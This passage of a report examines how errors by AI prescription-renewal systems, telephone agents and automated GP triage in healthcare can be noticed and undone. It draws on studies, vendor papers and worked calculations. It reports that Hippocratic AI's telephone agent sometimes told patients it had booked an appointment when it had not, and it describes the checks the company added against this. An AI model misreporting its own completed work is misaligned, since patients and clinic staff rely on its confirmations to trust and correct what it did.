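Often the clinic's system doesn't send the pharmacy a cancellation message. athenaOne sends one only for drugs that a provider in the same practice ordered through it, usually within the past year. If another clinic prescribed the drug, the doctor has to call the pharmacy. Pitts, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Discontinuation of outpatient medications*, examined 63,485 drugs that an academic health system discontinued in one month. Only 36.4% were electronic prescriptions from the same EHR, which could trigger a cancellation. Another 40.9% were on patients' lists because the patient had reported them or staff had added them from other records. Among high-risk drugs, 47% could trigger a cancellation.

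Whether the old prescription is cancelled also depends on which button the doctor chooses. *Ambulatory Medication Change Workflows' Effect on Communication to Pharmacies* (2025) compared five ways of recording a changed dose in a test version of an EHR. With the default settings, only "change" cancelled the old prescription in a single step at both the health system's own pharmacies and outside ones. "Taking differently" neither cancelled the old prescription nor created a new one. With some of the other functions, the health system's pharmacy and an outside pharmacy could end up with different prescriptions.

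The receiving pharmacy must also support the message. CancelRx has been part of the electronic prescribing standard since 2010, but it was optional for pharmacies, and few used it at first. By 2022, about 90% of pharmacies and 80% of prescribers had systems that could handle it.

A cancellation message that reaches a pharmacy may still leave a prescription active. athenaOne sends the message to the patient's preferred pharmacy, but the patient may have moved the prescription to another one. Surescripts counted 542,202 electronic prescription transfers between pharmacies in January 2026. The patient may also have a second prescription for the same drug, which stays active if the message cancels only the first.

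Automatic refills make a missed cancellation worse because the pharmacy may prepare another supply without anyone asking. In a letter to a medical journal, Villier, a physician in North Carolina, pointed to automated pharmacy refills as a cause of inappropriate refilling. It is unclear how often a failed cancellation leads to an automatic refill.

If the patient has already collected the drug, cancelling the prescription will not stop her from taking it, so someone has to tell her to stop.

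Cancellations can also be mistakes. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins read the records for 49 prescriptions that doctors had reordered after CancelRx came into use, and found 10 that someone might have cancelled unintentionally, according to Patient Safety Solutions. A doctor who notices such a mistake in athenaOne cannot withdraw the cancellation message and has to call the pharmacy. The patient may find out only when she goes to collect her drug.

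### How often pharmacies dispensed discontinued drugs

In an early study at a large group practice in Massachusetts, Adrienne Allen and Thomas Sequist looked at long-term drugs that can cause harm if misused, such as blood thinners, statins and diabetes tablets. Of 83,902 drugs that doctors had discontinued electronically, pharmacies dispensed 1,218 (1.5%) at least once in the next 12 months, according to ACP Internist's *‘Discontinued’ medications a problem when using EHRs* (2013).

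Patient Safety Solutions noted that the true rate was probably higher, because the researchers had data only from the practice's internal pharmacy. The researchers also reviewed the charts of patients who had received certain high-risk drugs and found potential harm in 12% of cases. HealthDay's *Discontinued Meds May Still Get Dispensed* reports that the problems included low blood pressure, possible allergic reactions, nausea and lightheadedness.

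Lourenco, Bursua and Groo (2016) described five cases in which a pharmacy dispensed a drug after the prescriber had discontinued it electronically. Becker's Hospital Review's *EHRs still regularly dispense discontinued prescriptions, study finds* describes a 69-year-old woman who was hospitalized after her pharmacy kept dispensing a drug that her physician had stopped. Such cases show that the error can do serious harm, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

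*Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation* (Pitts, Olson and colleagues, 2023) followed 53,298 discontinued electronic prescriptions for 17,451 patients at Johns Hopkins over two years. The health system's pharmacies dispensed 8.0% of discontinued prescriptions within six months of discontinuation before CancelRx, and 1.4% afterwards. The drop was immediate and lasting, which suggests that CancelRx caused it, although the study had no comparison group.

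The 8.0% is much higher than the 1.5% in Massachusetts, probably because the studies counted different things. The Johns Hopkins study included only prescriptions that doctors had sent to pharmacies the researchers could observe.

After the change, the EHR still sent no cancellation for 3,684 discontinued prescriptions (14.1%). The researchers thought this explained most of the remaining errors, according to Healio's *CancelRx linked to ‘immediate, persistent’ reduction in medication dispensing* (2023). A rough calculation supports them. If pharmacies had dispensed those prescriptions at the old rate of 8.0%, they would have made about 293 of the 369 errors the study found. On the same assumption, the error rate when a cancellation was sent was only about 0.3%. The researchers also wanted prescribers to see the outcome of each cancellation in real time, so they would know when to call the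 pharmacy.

*CancelRx implementation* (Watterson et al., 2022) compared the work of pharmacy staff at UW Health before and after the change. The pharmacies' cancellation rate rose from 34% to 93%, according to a summary by Surescripts. According to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *CancelRx*, a related UW Health study counted a cancellation as successful if the pharmacy's software recorded it within 72 hours. A cancellation that takes three days will usually prevent next month's refill, but it won't stop a patient from collecting the drug the same afternoon.

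Figures from both health systems show that CancelRx reduces the number of stopped drugs that reach patients. This should reduce harm, but by an unknown amount, because the figures don't include injuries.

Clinics now use CancelRx routinely. They sent about 4 million cancellation requests in 2018, when Surescripts complained that most of CancelRx's potential was going unused. They sent 255.5 million in 2024, about one for every ten electronic prescriptions (Surescripts, 2025), and 277.8 million in 2025, according to a later Surescripts report. Some of these requests will have failed.

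### A mistaken renewal, hour by hour

The following example is invented, but the drug, meloxicam, is on Utah's list. Meloxicam is an anti-inflammatory painkiller that raises the risk of bleeding in someone who takes a blood thinner.

At 9:00 on Monday, a patient asks an AI system to renew her meloxicam. She mentions that another doctor has put her on a blood thinner, but the system overlooks the interaction between the two drugs and sends the renewal at 9:30. The renewal is for 60 tablets, one a day, which the pharmacy will supply in two lots of 30. She collects the first lot at 17:00 and takes a tablet that evening.

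A physician reviews the case at 10:00 on Thursday, sees the mistake and sends a cancellation. The pharmacy confirms it within minutes, so the patient will not get the second lot. By then she has taken three tablets and has 27 left in her bathroom cabinet. If a nurse reaches her by telephone that afternoon, she can stop before taking any more. If nobody reaches her until Saturday morning, she will have taken two more.

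The outcome depends heavily on when the review happens. The table assumes that the pharmacy acts on the cancellation immediately, that someone reaches the patient the same day, and that she collects the second supply just before the first runs out.

| Time of review | Tablets already taken | Tablets a phone call can stop | Tablets a cancellation can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 15:00 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
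| Thursday, 10:00 | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Monday, five weeks later | 35 | 25 | 0 |

On the first day, the cancellation alone solves the problem if it arrives before she collects the drug. By Thursday, it keeps only half of the supply from reaching her, and the other half requires a phone call. After five weeks, it can no longer stop any of the supply. The correction window therefore differs from tablet to tablet, closing on Monday evening for the first and staying open for almost two months for the last.

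The benefit of a late review depends on the kind of error. If the system renews a statin at an outdated dose, three days of tablets will rarely matter, and a review on Thursday prevents nearly all the harm. If the patient has become allergic to the drug, the first tablet may be enough to put her in hospital. The meloxicam falls in between, because each tablet adds to the risk of bleeding, and she may go weeks without a bleed or have one on the second day.

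Sometimes whoever cancels a prescription also has to replace it. A patient whose blood thinner was renewed at the wrong dose needs the right dose the same day, because stopping the drug leaves her unprotected against clots.

### Recall in the Utah agreement

The signed agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has no procedure for recalling a renewal after the system has sent it. In the second phase, physicians review every renewal afterwards. The agreement lists what they must assess, such as the drug-interaction check, but does not specify what they must do if they find a mistake, how quickly, or who contacts the patient.

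The performance measures have the same gap. Doctronic must eventually measure how long it takes to send a prescription after a patient requests it, but it does not have to measure how long it takes to confirm a cancellation after an error is discovered. The agreement also does not require the company to report how many renewals physicians later withdrew.

The Utah Department of Commerce did not mention recall in its April 2026 reply to the medical board either. It wrote that the pilot analyses disagreements between the AI and physicians and scores their risk. This analysis helps the state decide whether the system is safe enough to advance, but it doesn't recover tablets that a patient already has.

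Doctronic may have its own cancellation procedure, and a physician could presumably cancel a renewal in the ordinary way. The missing requirement matters little while physicians approve each renewal in advance. Once they stop, the state will need to know that a mistaken renewal can be withdrawn. Reasonable conditions for ending advance approval would be a deadline for review, a confirmed cancellation and a call to the patient.

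### What carries over to AI agents

If an AI renewal reaches the pharmacy as an ordinary electronic prescription, the pharmacy should handle its cancellation in much the same way as any other. The Johns Hopkins results give some reason to expect that a cancellation will prevent later refills, as long as somebody sends it.

The patient's usual doctor may be unable to send an electronic cancellation for a prescription that an AI renewed. Suppose the patient sees her family doctor two weeks after the renewal, and the doctor decides to stop the drug. The doctor's EHR did not issue the renewal, so under rules like athenaOne's it will not send a cancellation. The EHR might cancel the doctor's own expired prescription while the AI's renewal stays active. The doctor would have to call the pharmacy to stop the renewal, but may not know it exists.

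The studies also begin when a prescriber decides to stop a drug, so they provide evidence about the time to correct an error but almost none about the time to notice it. When an agent makes a mistake, someone first has to notice it, which could take much longer than sending the cancellation message.

The studies also examined a different kind of error. Most of the drugs had presumably been appropriate when the doctor prescribed them, and the researchers looked at supplies that patients received after the doctor discontinued them. A mistaken AI renewal is wrong from the first supply, which CancelRx can stop only if the cancellation reaches the pharmacy before the patient collects the drug. CancelRx's success in preventing later refills does not show how often a cancellation would arrive in time.

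If a company discovers that its software has been overlooking a particular drug interaction, it can search its logs for every affected renewal and send all the cancellations at once, whereas a clinic would struggle to find every case in which its doctors had made the same mistake. But if the company found 400 such renewals, about 30 of the cancellations would go unconfirmed at the rates in the Johns Hopkins pilot, and staff would still have to telephone every patient who had already collected the drug.

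## Telephone agents that book appointments and check on patients

Telephone agents can change a booking or a record during a call, so a mistake may take effect before the patient hangs up. Some agents answer calls to a clinic, while others call patients, for example to offer a cancer test or explain how to prepare for a colonoscopy.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Amazon Connect Health, an agent that answers calls. AWS launched it in March 2026 with identity checks for callers and a preview version of booking, and announced an expansion on 17 November. The agent can now handle a whole call by itself, day or night, even when the caller has several requests. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, gives the example of a patient who books a visit, requests a refill and asks about parking without being transferred between departments.

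According to AWS's *Amazon Connect Health*, the agent can book, move and cancel visits, take requests for refills and renewals, send a link for resetting a portal password, and answer questions about directions or opening hours. Requests for controlled substances and consultations about medication always go to a pharmacist. AWS does not claim that the agent can authorise refills, which Doctronic's system does in Utah.

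Hippocratic AI, a California company, sells agents that call patients and others that answer calls. In its Polaris system, one large language model holds the conversation and more than 30 others check for particular risks, such as an overdose or an abnormal laboratory value. The company's own paper, *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), reports more than 10 million real patient calls.

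### One call, step by step

Suppose a patient rings her clinic at nine in the evening to book a visit with her doctor, and the AWS agent answers. It first checks who she is. AWS's *Agent customization*, a guide for health systems, sets out three steps:

1. her phone number or medical record number
2. her date of birth
3. her ZIP code or the last four digits of her Social Security number

A clinic that chooses to verify callers by phone number, date of birth and ZIP code cannot be sure that the caller is the patient, because a close relative would often know all three.

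The agent then works out what she wants. AWS's *Announcing agentic AI for healthcare patient engagement in Amazon Connect (Preview)* describes the next steps for a booking. The agent finds a doctor from her care team, checks her insurance, asks which days and times suit her, and offers open slots from the clinic's calendar. Once she picks one, the agent books it and sends a confirmation. For specialist visits, it follows the health system's triage rules.

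A setting that AWS calls "AI autonomy" determines whether a person checks the booking. A health system can let the agent book directly, or have it collect the patient's preferences and leave the final step to staff. Two clinics with the same product may therefore supervise it differently, and a caller has no obvious way to tell which arrangement a clinic uses. Clinics can also add their own conditions. In an example from Healthcare Dive, a clinic lets the agent book an expensive service only after the insurer has approved it.

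The agent transfers the call to staff if the patient asks for a person, sounds frustrated, describes an emergency or wants something outside its tasks, or after three failed attempts at a task. Fixed rules trigger some of these transfers, so they don't depend entirely on the language model's judgement. According to Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust*, the company's agents can hand a call to a human nurse while the patient is still on the line. But a transfer only helps if someone is on duty, and a clinic can buy an agent that answers all night without having staff available to take the calls it transfers.

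Hippocratic AI's agents also fill in forms, such as health questionnaires. One program records the answers during the call, and another reads the whole transcript afterwards to find answers that the patient gave late or changed. For names, dates and medication names, the agent reads the answer back and records it only if the patient confirms it.

### What the developers' tests measured

AWS tested its agent on language models that played patients with different profiles and tasks. AWS's *How We Built Healthcare AI You Can Trust* reports that the agent succeeded in 92.3% of identity checks, 88.5% of insurance checks and 78.2% of scheduling tasks. AWS compares these results with an industry average for call centres, which solve about 70% of problems on the first call. However, real callers may be much easier or harder to handle than simulated patients.

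The scheduling result also doesn't show how the other 21.8% of tasks ended. If the agent transferred the call, the patient lost a few minutes, but if it booked the wrong visit and marked the task complete, she may have lost weeks. A clinic would need separate figures for the two outcomes.

Hippocratic AI instead had nurses and doctors pose as patients, talk to the agent and flag anything that worried them. The company's nurses then reviewed the flagged conversations, and physicians decided the difficult cases. 6,527 clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, assessed 306,965 conversations. The final version gave correct advice in 99.58% of conversations. Its advice could have caused minor harm in 0.08%, and the reviewers found none that risked severe harm.

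Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3.0* states that the company hired the clinicians and used what they found to improve the system between versions. The test was much larger than most in medical AI, but the published margins of error imply that roughly 60,000 of the conversations involved the final version. Finding no severe errors in that many conversations cannot rule out a true rate of one in 20,000, which would mean 500 severe errors in 10 million calls.

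Clinicians who act as patients are also unrepresentative, because a nurse acting out a heart attack knows which symptom matters and what to call it, while real patients often describe it differently. AuntMinnieEurope reported that Panagiotis Kouvaros, a researcher who tests AI systems, gave a radiologists' conference the example of a triage agent that correctly flags a textbook description of a heart attack but can classify the same case as a minor muscular complaint when the wording changes.

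Mukherjee and colleagues also compare a newer version of Polaris with human clinicians. They report that the system gave correct advice 99.9% of the time and the clinicians 81.2%. The clinicians' advice could have caused minor harm in 4.1% of cases. The paper does not give the number of clinicians or describe the cases they handled, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

The agent has also become less likely to escalate calls to humans. Between June and August 2025, the share of connected calls that it either transferred at once or marked for human review within 24 hours fell from 3.4% to 0.77%. The company attributes the fall to fewer unnecessary escalations. Its report that escalation errors occurred in only 0.07% of calls, and were all harmless, supports this explanation. But reviewers of these calls, like Doctronic's physicians in Utah, can judge only what the patient told the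 agent.

### Field studies of outreach calls

In September 2024, WellSpan Health, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, used Hippocratic AI's agent to call 1,878 people who were due for colorectal cancer screening and had no active account on WellSpan's website. Over about a week, the agent called to offer them a stool test to do at home. Bhimani, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities*, found that 18.2% of the 517 Spanish speakers accepted a kit, compared with 7.1% of the 1,361 English speakers. This was partly because the agent reached a larger share of the Spanish speakers. Among the people it reached, about 26% of Spanish speakers and 13% of English speakers accepted.

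The researchers adjusted for call length and other factors and still found that Spanish speakers were twice as likely to accept. But ordering a kit makes a call longer, so adjusting for length makes the comparison harder to interpret.

The study's findings on language are encouraging, since many people expect AI to serve non-English speakers worse. But the study provides little evidence about whether the calls work. Every patient in it was on the agent's call list, so there was no comparison group that got a call from a person, a letter or nothing, and the researchers had no data on who completed the test. Employees of Hippocratic AI and WellSpan were among the authors.

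People who accept a kit don't always use it. *Harnessing conversational generative artificial intelligence and natural language processing*, a paper on screening in the Azores, describes a Catalan trial of people who had not returned their kit within 14 days. With usual care, 53.7% completed the test, and a text reminder raised this to 64.2%. The paper also cites a review in which text reminders increased participation in colorectal screening by only 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The WellSpan agent persuaded 10% of the people on its list to accept a kit. This figure can't be compared directly with the review's because it counts people who said yes on the phone, while the review measured participation in screening.

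The evidence on blood pressure is thinner. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a home-monitoring programme in kidney care with 5,590 older adults in 18 states. After a single welcome call from the agent, the share of calls that patients completed rose from 46.2% to 62.4%. The company says this led to more reliable blood-pressure monitoring and faster follow-up of abnormal values, but it gives no blood-pressure readings and describes no control group.

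Chatbots are a rough comparison for telephone agents. *Effectiveness of chatbot interventions in individuals for hypertension management* reviewed nine studies, five of which reported blood pressure. In one, patients who used a chatbot were 16% more likely to have controlled blood pressure after a year than patients who received usual care. Two others found no significant difference. An AI call about blood pressure might therefore help, but the number of completed calls does not measure whether it does.

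WellSpan then used the agent much more widely. Over 13 months it held nearly two million conversations and came to handle more than half of the primary care appointments that patients made by phone. Fewer than 3% of patients refused to talk to it. Of 1,627 patients preparing for a colonoscopy, 460 scored whether they would recommend the agent, giving it an average of 8.65 out of 10, but people who hung up early probably liked it less. The agent also tried to give 11,000 patients their normal mammogram results and completed the conversation with 2,734 of them, so the health system still needed another way to inform most of the others.

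### What the patient can see

A patient may not know that she is talking to software. AWS's product page does not mention an announcement that the caller is speaking to an AI, so whether patients are told depends on each health system and the disclosure laws that apply to it. Mukherjee and colleagues write that WellSpan's patients knew they were talking to an AI system, although the agent is called Ana.

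The confirmation message is the patient's best chance of noticing a mistake, and its content matters more when she makes several requests in one call. Suppose she moves an appointment and asks for a refill. If the message gives only the new date, she can't tell from it whether the agent passed on the refill request or which drug it named. A better message would list every change, including any visit the agent cancelled, and every request still awaiting a staff decision.

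A recording would settle what she said and what the agent replied. But neither company's product description mentions a way for patients to hear the recording or read the transcript, so a patient who suspects a mistake would have to ask the clinic.

Hippocratic AI's agents also use details from a patient's earlier calls. In one example from the paper, a man's main motivation is to live long enough to see his daughter get married, and the agent draws on this when he complains about his blood-pressure cuff. The system extracts such details from conversations and stores them outside the EHR, so a patient or doctor who reads the chart will not find them, even though they influence what the agent tells the patient. If a detail is wrong, the patient may only find out when it comes up in a later call.

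### What staff can see

An employee who takes over a call from the AWS agent sees a summary of what the patient wants, her preferences, whether she passed the identity check and what has happened so far. In AWS's example, a patient books an appointment and then asks for an accessible room, and the employee's screen shows the booking and the reason for the transfer. AWS advertises that patients don't have to repeat themselves, but this also removes a chance to catch errors. If the agent misheard the patient, the summary will probably contain the same mistake, and an employee who trusts it has no reason to ask her again.

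If the agent completes the call alone, staff may see only the new appointment unless they look further. AWS's *Amazon Connect release notes* describe a tool on the company's general call-centre platform that shows the call transcript next to a trace of each step the agent took, including the data it sent to other software. But clinics can also run the agent on another company's phone system, where staff may not have the same view.

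Temple Health in Philadelphia began using the agent in June 2026 to check callers' identities, and the agent was soon handling thousands of calls a week. Staff at a clinic with that many calls will read few of the transcripts unless software picks out the ones that matter. The clinic also bears the consequences of anything they miss. According to TechInformed, AWS states in its user guide that the product is not a medical device and that healthcare providers keep full responsibility for coordinating patients' care.

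### Mistakes that a new booking cannot fix

Patients can hardly detect when a telephone agent says it has booked an appointment but has not. Hippocratic AI audited thousands of scheduling conversations and found this mistake in 0.49% of them. The company then added a program that checks the clinic's calendar during the call and corrects the agent, which reduced the rate to 0.13%, or about one in 770 conversations. Mukherjee and colleagues report that a further check caught the remaining cases within minutes, early enough for staff to ring the patient back. They do not say how many patients staff reached.

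Staff can correct an appointment missing from the schedule until the patient needs to be seen. She loses almost nothing if they ring her the same evening, but if they can't reach her, she may arrive two weeks later to find that nobody expects her and have to join the queue again. Clinics could probably prevent most of this harm by sending confirmations from the scheduling system itself, so that patients receive one only if the appointment exists, and by telling patients to call if none arrives.

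Mishearing is harder to catch. Over the phone, "no" can sound like "now" and "five" like "fine", and speech software may take the Spanish "sí" for the letter C. Hippocratic AI added a second check for one-word replies, which cut the error rate for those replies from 2.4% to 0.2%. Its staff also rechecked the forms from a random 2.5% of calls in late 2025 and corrected at least one answer in about one in 200 of those calls. Most patients with a wrong answer on their form would not have known about it.

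Some automatic checks catch such errors better than others. A program that checks the calendar can detect when the agent was wrong because it uses an independent source. A program that checks the transcript has only the words the speech software produced. If the software wrote "no" when the patient said "now", every model that reads the transcript starts from the same mistake, so adding more models may not help much. Reading the answer back to the patient works better because she knows what she said.

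The most dangerous mistake may be missing a symptom while booking the appointment correctly. Suppose a woman calls to move a routine check-up and mentions that she has felt "a bit tight" climbing the stairs. The agent treats this as small talk and moves the visit from Thursday to a date three weeks later, as she asked. The confirmation is accurate and she is satisfied with the call, so nobody sees anything to correct. But if the tightness comes from her heart, she needed a nurse that day.

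Patients mention at least one symptom in 2.74% of Hippocratic AI's scheduling calls. The company describes one caller who had fallen several times, hit her head and felt very weak. The agent recognised the danger and transferred her to a member of staff. Because her symptoms were numerous and serious, the case shows little about how the agent handles a single vague remark.

### Benefits, objections and replies

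The risk that an agent misses a symptom has to be weighed against the calls that nobody answers, because a patient who hangs up while on hold doesn't report her symptoms to anyone. At UC San Diego Health, the number of callers who gave up before getting help fell by 30% after the hospital introduced the AWS agent, and by up to 60% in some departments, an AWS spokesperson told Newsweek. However, these figures come from identity checks and don't measure how well the agent books appointments.

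Supporters also point to long waits for care. In American cities, patients wait an average of 23.5 days for a routine physical with a family doctor, according to a 2025 survey that Kayser cites. An agent can shorten the time on hold and perhaps fill cancelled slots faster, but it doesn't give doctors more time to see patients. If it makes booking easier without adding appointments, the wait could grow.

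The benefit for people who don't speak English depends on the product. Hippocratic AI's agents speak English, Spanish and Arabic, and can switch languages during a call. When one patient answered a heatwave safety call and said in Spanish that they spoke no English, the agent continued in Spanish. AWS's *Amazon Connect Health FAQs*, written before the November expansion, list English as the only language for patients' calls.

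The case for using agents to make outreach calls is strongest when no person would otherwise have called. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* argues that agents let health systems contact entire populations, for example to remind people about vaccinations or check on older people in extreme heat. Without the agent, these people would usually get a letter or no contact, so even a mediocre call may help, as long as a patient who reports a worrying symptom reaches someone who can act on it.

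Hatim Abdulhussein, who heads an NHS innovation organisation in southeast England, told the radiologists' conference that "every agent should be paired with a human". If this means a person listens to each call, it would cancel most of the savings. WellSpan's agent talks for about 850 hours a week, which the company equates to 28 full-time employees, and listening to the calls would take just as long.

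A clinic could instead have a nurse read the transcript of every call in which the patient mentioned a symptom. At Hippocratic AI's rate, a clinic with 5,000 scheduling calls a week would have about 137 such calls, or roughly 20 a day. If the nurse read them within hours, she could still ring the woman with the tight chest that day. The software might miss a vaguely described symptom, so the nurse would also need to read a random sample of the other calls.

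Nurses and call-centre staff also have reason to worry about their jobs. Mukherjee and colleagues reply that the agents support staff and do not replace them. WellSpan's experience partly supports this. Its call centre was so short-staffed that it covered only half of the primary care practices, and with the agent it covers all of them. But Mukherjee and colleagues also count it as a gain that the call centre can handle twice the work without hiring. A fully staffed clinic could use the same gain to cut jobs, and would then have fewer people to take the calls that the agent transfers.

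## Automated triage that decides who is seen and when

Triage software decides how soon a patient needs care and which appointments she can choose from, whereas telephone agents mostly give callers the appointment they ask for. If the software rates an urgent case too low (under-triage), the patient waits for care she needs quickly. Over-triage, the opposite error, uses up urgent appointments that sicker patients need.

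Smart Triage, made by the London company Rapid Health, allocates appointments at GP (family doctor) practices in England. More than 200 practices and groups of practices use it, covering around three million patients, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*. Patients open it through their practice's website or, since 2026, through the NHS App.

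### From the answers to a booked slot

Suppose a patient has had a cough for two weeks and opens the form at ten in the evening. The software matches her personal details to the practice's electronic health records. She types her symptom into a search box and then answers multiple-choice questions, some of which include the option "I am not sure".

The software checks a patient's answers against lists of warning signs (red and amber flags) and assigns the request to an urgency category. Rapid Health's data-protection pack for practices (2025) describes what happens next. If the practice allows direct booking, the patient picks from appointments that fit the category, and the answers go into the patient's record. If the system offers no appointment, the patient can send the request to an inbox for staff to decide what to do. The system may also advise the patient to go to an emergency department.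 The triage takes three and a half minutes on average, according to Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App*.

Each practice decides how much to leave to the software but cannot change the clinical rules. Rapid Health's *Service Definition* (2026) says that the company maintains these rules centrally, while customers decide where to direct patients based on the results, such as to a particular clinic or type of appointment. A mistake in the rules could therefore affect patients at every practice using the software, although the company could also correct it for all of them at once.

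### Fixed rules, sold as AI

Rapid Health's Smart Triage triages patients by fixed rules, although the NHS Innovation Accelerator, which promotes new health technology, calls it "fully autonomous" and "AI-powered". Suwar (2024), in *Evaluation of AI-Enhanced Triage in Primary Care*, describes it as rule-based, with no machine learning. Rapid Health told practices the same in November 2025 and added that the product uses no large language model. Two months later, in its description for public buyers, the company mentioned "AI-enabled components" without identifying them. It may have added a machine-learning model in between, or the phrase may be marketing.

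Smart Triage is ordinary automation, not an AI agent, because it applies fixed logic to structured answers. Like an agent, though, it works through several steps towards a goal, books the slot and can write in the record, all without human involvement. A patient given the wrong appointment has just as much trouble finding out what happened and undoing it as if an AI agent had booked it.

Fixed rules make errors easier to investigate because the same answers always produce the same category, and the company can trace which rule applied. However, the rules cover only the symptoms and answers that somebody thought to include.

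### The evaluation at the Groves

The Groves Medical Centre, a practice in Surrey and south-west London, introduced Smart Triage in October 2023. An outside evaluator, Unity Insights, studied the results until February 2024. Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, part of an NHS network that supports innovation, provided the funding.

The satisfaction scores in the table come from Suwar, and the other figures from Health Tech World's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in waiting times with autonomous AI triage* (2024).

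| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a pre-bookable appointment | 11 days | 3 days |
| Share of requests made by phone | 88% | 18% |
| Share of requests for a same-day appointment | Over 62% | 19% |
| Length of a GP appointment | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Overall patient satisfaction | 93% | 89% |

After the change, the system allocated 91% of appointments without staff involvement, and the practice received 47% fewer calls at peak hours. Suwar also reports that 73% of patients found the system easier to use than the previous one, so the slightly lower satisfaction score may not reflect dislike of the software.

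The wait fell by eight days, in winter and without extra staff, which is a large improvement. But the evaluation compared one practice with its own past, and other things changed at the same time. GP appointments became 50% longer, and the number per day rose by 8%. If every appointment had grown that much, the same staff would have had to provide about 62% more appointment time. Either some of that time came from elsewhere, perhaps from hours that doctors had spent on triage, or only some clinicians offered the longer appointments.

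The accounts also differ on how much same-day demand fell. Griffiths (2024), in *AI-powered triage boosts patient access*, reports a 69% drop, which matches the fall from 62% to 19%, but Suwar reports a 32% drop. They may have counted different things.

The high rate of automatic booking does not appear to be unique to the Groves. Digital Health's *Midlands GP surgery reduces ‘8am rush’ through online triage* reports that the system processed more than 20,000 medical requests in five months at a group practice in Sutton Coldfield with 54,000 patients, and that patients booked 82% of appointments immediately.

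Neither Health Tech World nor Suwar reports how many urgent cases Smart Triage missed at the Groves or how many safety incidents occurred. The closest figure is a 70% fall in patients who needed a repeat appointment, which Health Tech World attributes to patients getting the right care the first time. But repeat appointments could also fall if patients became sicker and went to hospital instead of returning to the practice.

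The fall in same-day requests is ambiguous for a similar reason. Many patients had probably asked for a same-day visit because the alternative was an 11-day wait, and they stopped when the wait became shorter. But same-day visits would also fall if the software rated urgent cases too low. Someone would have to check individual cases to tell these explanations apart.

### Patients who cannot use it

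Smart Triage accepts medical requests only from people aged 16 or over. Depending on the practice, a patient without an email address in her record may be unable to book for herself, because the system uses that address to warn her if someone else makes a request in her name. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) lists other obstacles to online triage in general, such as poor English, disability, unstable internet access and forms that time out.

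These patients can still phone, and with fewer people calling at eight in the morning they may get through sooner. The Groves evaluation examined health inequalities, but Health Tech World gives no results for particular groups of patients.

Online access may also depend on the time of day. Rapid Health's *Better manage patient demand with smarter triage in primary care* explains that the software can switch off online requests when no same-day appointments remain. A patient who falls ill in the afternoon would then have to phone.

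If a patient stops partway through the questions, or leaves because no appointment suits her, the system stores no personal data about her. The practice never learns that she tried, so it cannot tell how many patients gave up. The form warns patients that the GP will not receive a cancelled request. Storing no personal data protects their privacy, but an evaluation based on completed requests will leave out the people who had the most trouble with the form.

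### Why under-triage is hard to notice

A nurse in a waiting room may notice that a patient has turned pale, but when software books the appointment, a clinician may not see or hear the patient until the visit. If the software's rules miss a warning sign, nobody receives an alert, and the record shows only a routine request and booking.

The patient is also unlikely to notice a mistake. She sees a list of appointments, and Rapid Health does not say that it tells her which urgency category she received. Its standard emails leave out what she said in her request, which protects the privacy of people who share an email address but means she can't use the emails to check her answers. She may even find a later appointment reassuring, because the system asked about her symptoms before offering it.

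The practice can see more than the patient can. Her answers are usually in her record, and a log shows who handled the request and what they did. Processed requests stay in the practice's inbox for two weeks, and the company keeps a copy for 400 days in case of an investigation. Staff who suspect an error can check these records, and they can report a rating they disagree with to the company through a button labelled "Improve Logic".

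Suppose a patient has a blood clot in her leg and describes the swelling as mild. On Monday evening, the software rates her request as routine. She could have an appointment on Tuesday, but she chooses Friday because of work. Her choice would be typical. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* reports that patients see an average of 61 slots and usually choose one three to seven days ahead. On Friday, the GP recognises the danger and sends her to hospital.

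By then her treatment has been delayed by four days. Even the GP who finds the clot may assume that her leg got worse during the week, and so not record a triage error.

### How many missed cases a review would find

In an invented example, a practice receives 10,000 medical requests, 1% of which are urgent, and the software recognises 95% of the urgent ones.

urgent requests = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

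missed cases = 100 × 0.05 = 5

If the software rates the other 9,900 requests correctly, it makes 9,905 non-urgent decisions, and five of them are wrong. A clinician who reviews a random 5% of those decisions will read about 495. The expected number of missed cases among them is

5 × 0.05 = 0.25.

On average, the clinician would find one missed case in every four such reviews. The chance of finding none in a single review is about 0.95⁵, or 77%. The next table repeats the calculation for software that is better or worse at recognising urgent cases.

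| Urgent cases recognised | Cases missed | Expected finds in a 5% review | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.25 | 77% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 80% | 20 | 1 | 36% |

A review that finds no errors is weak evidence of safety. Even if the software missed one urgent case in five, more than a third of reviews would find no missed cases. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the original five missed cases, staff would have to review about 45% of the non-urgent decisions. These calculations also assume that the reviewer recognises every error, even though she reads the same preset answers that misled the software.

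High agreement with clinicians can be just as uninformative. Suwar reports 95.82% agreement for Visiba, another rule-based triage system in English general practice. In the example, software that rated every request as non-urgent would agree with a perfect clinician 99% of the time and miss all 100 urgent cases. Visiba may be very good at recognising urgent patients, but we can't tell from the overall agreement rate.

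Clinicians could find missed cases more efficiently by reviewing patients who went to an emergency department within days of a non-urgent rating, since missed cases are likely to be among them. If there were 100 such patients, and they included four of the five missed cases, a clinician could find those four by reading 100 records. The practice would need data from hospitals, and the review would come too late to prevent the delay in those patients' care.

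To prevent the delay, someone has to read the answers soon after the patient books. Rapid Health lets practices review booked requests before the notes go into the record. Sutton Coldfield received roughly 190 requests per working day, so reading them all at a minute each would take about three hours. A practice of that size might be able to spare the time. However, at the invented error rate, the reader would come across only one missed case in every 2,000 requests, or about one every two weeks, so they would be tempted to trust the software and skim.

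### The test of ChatGPT Health

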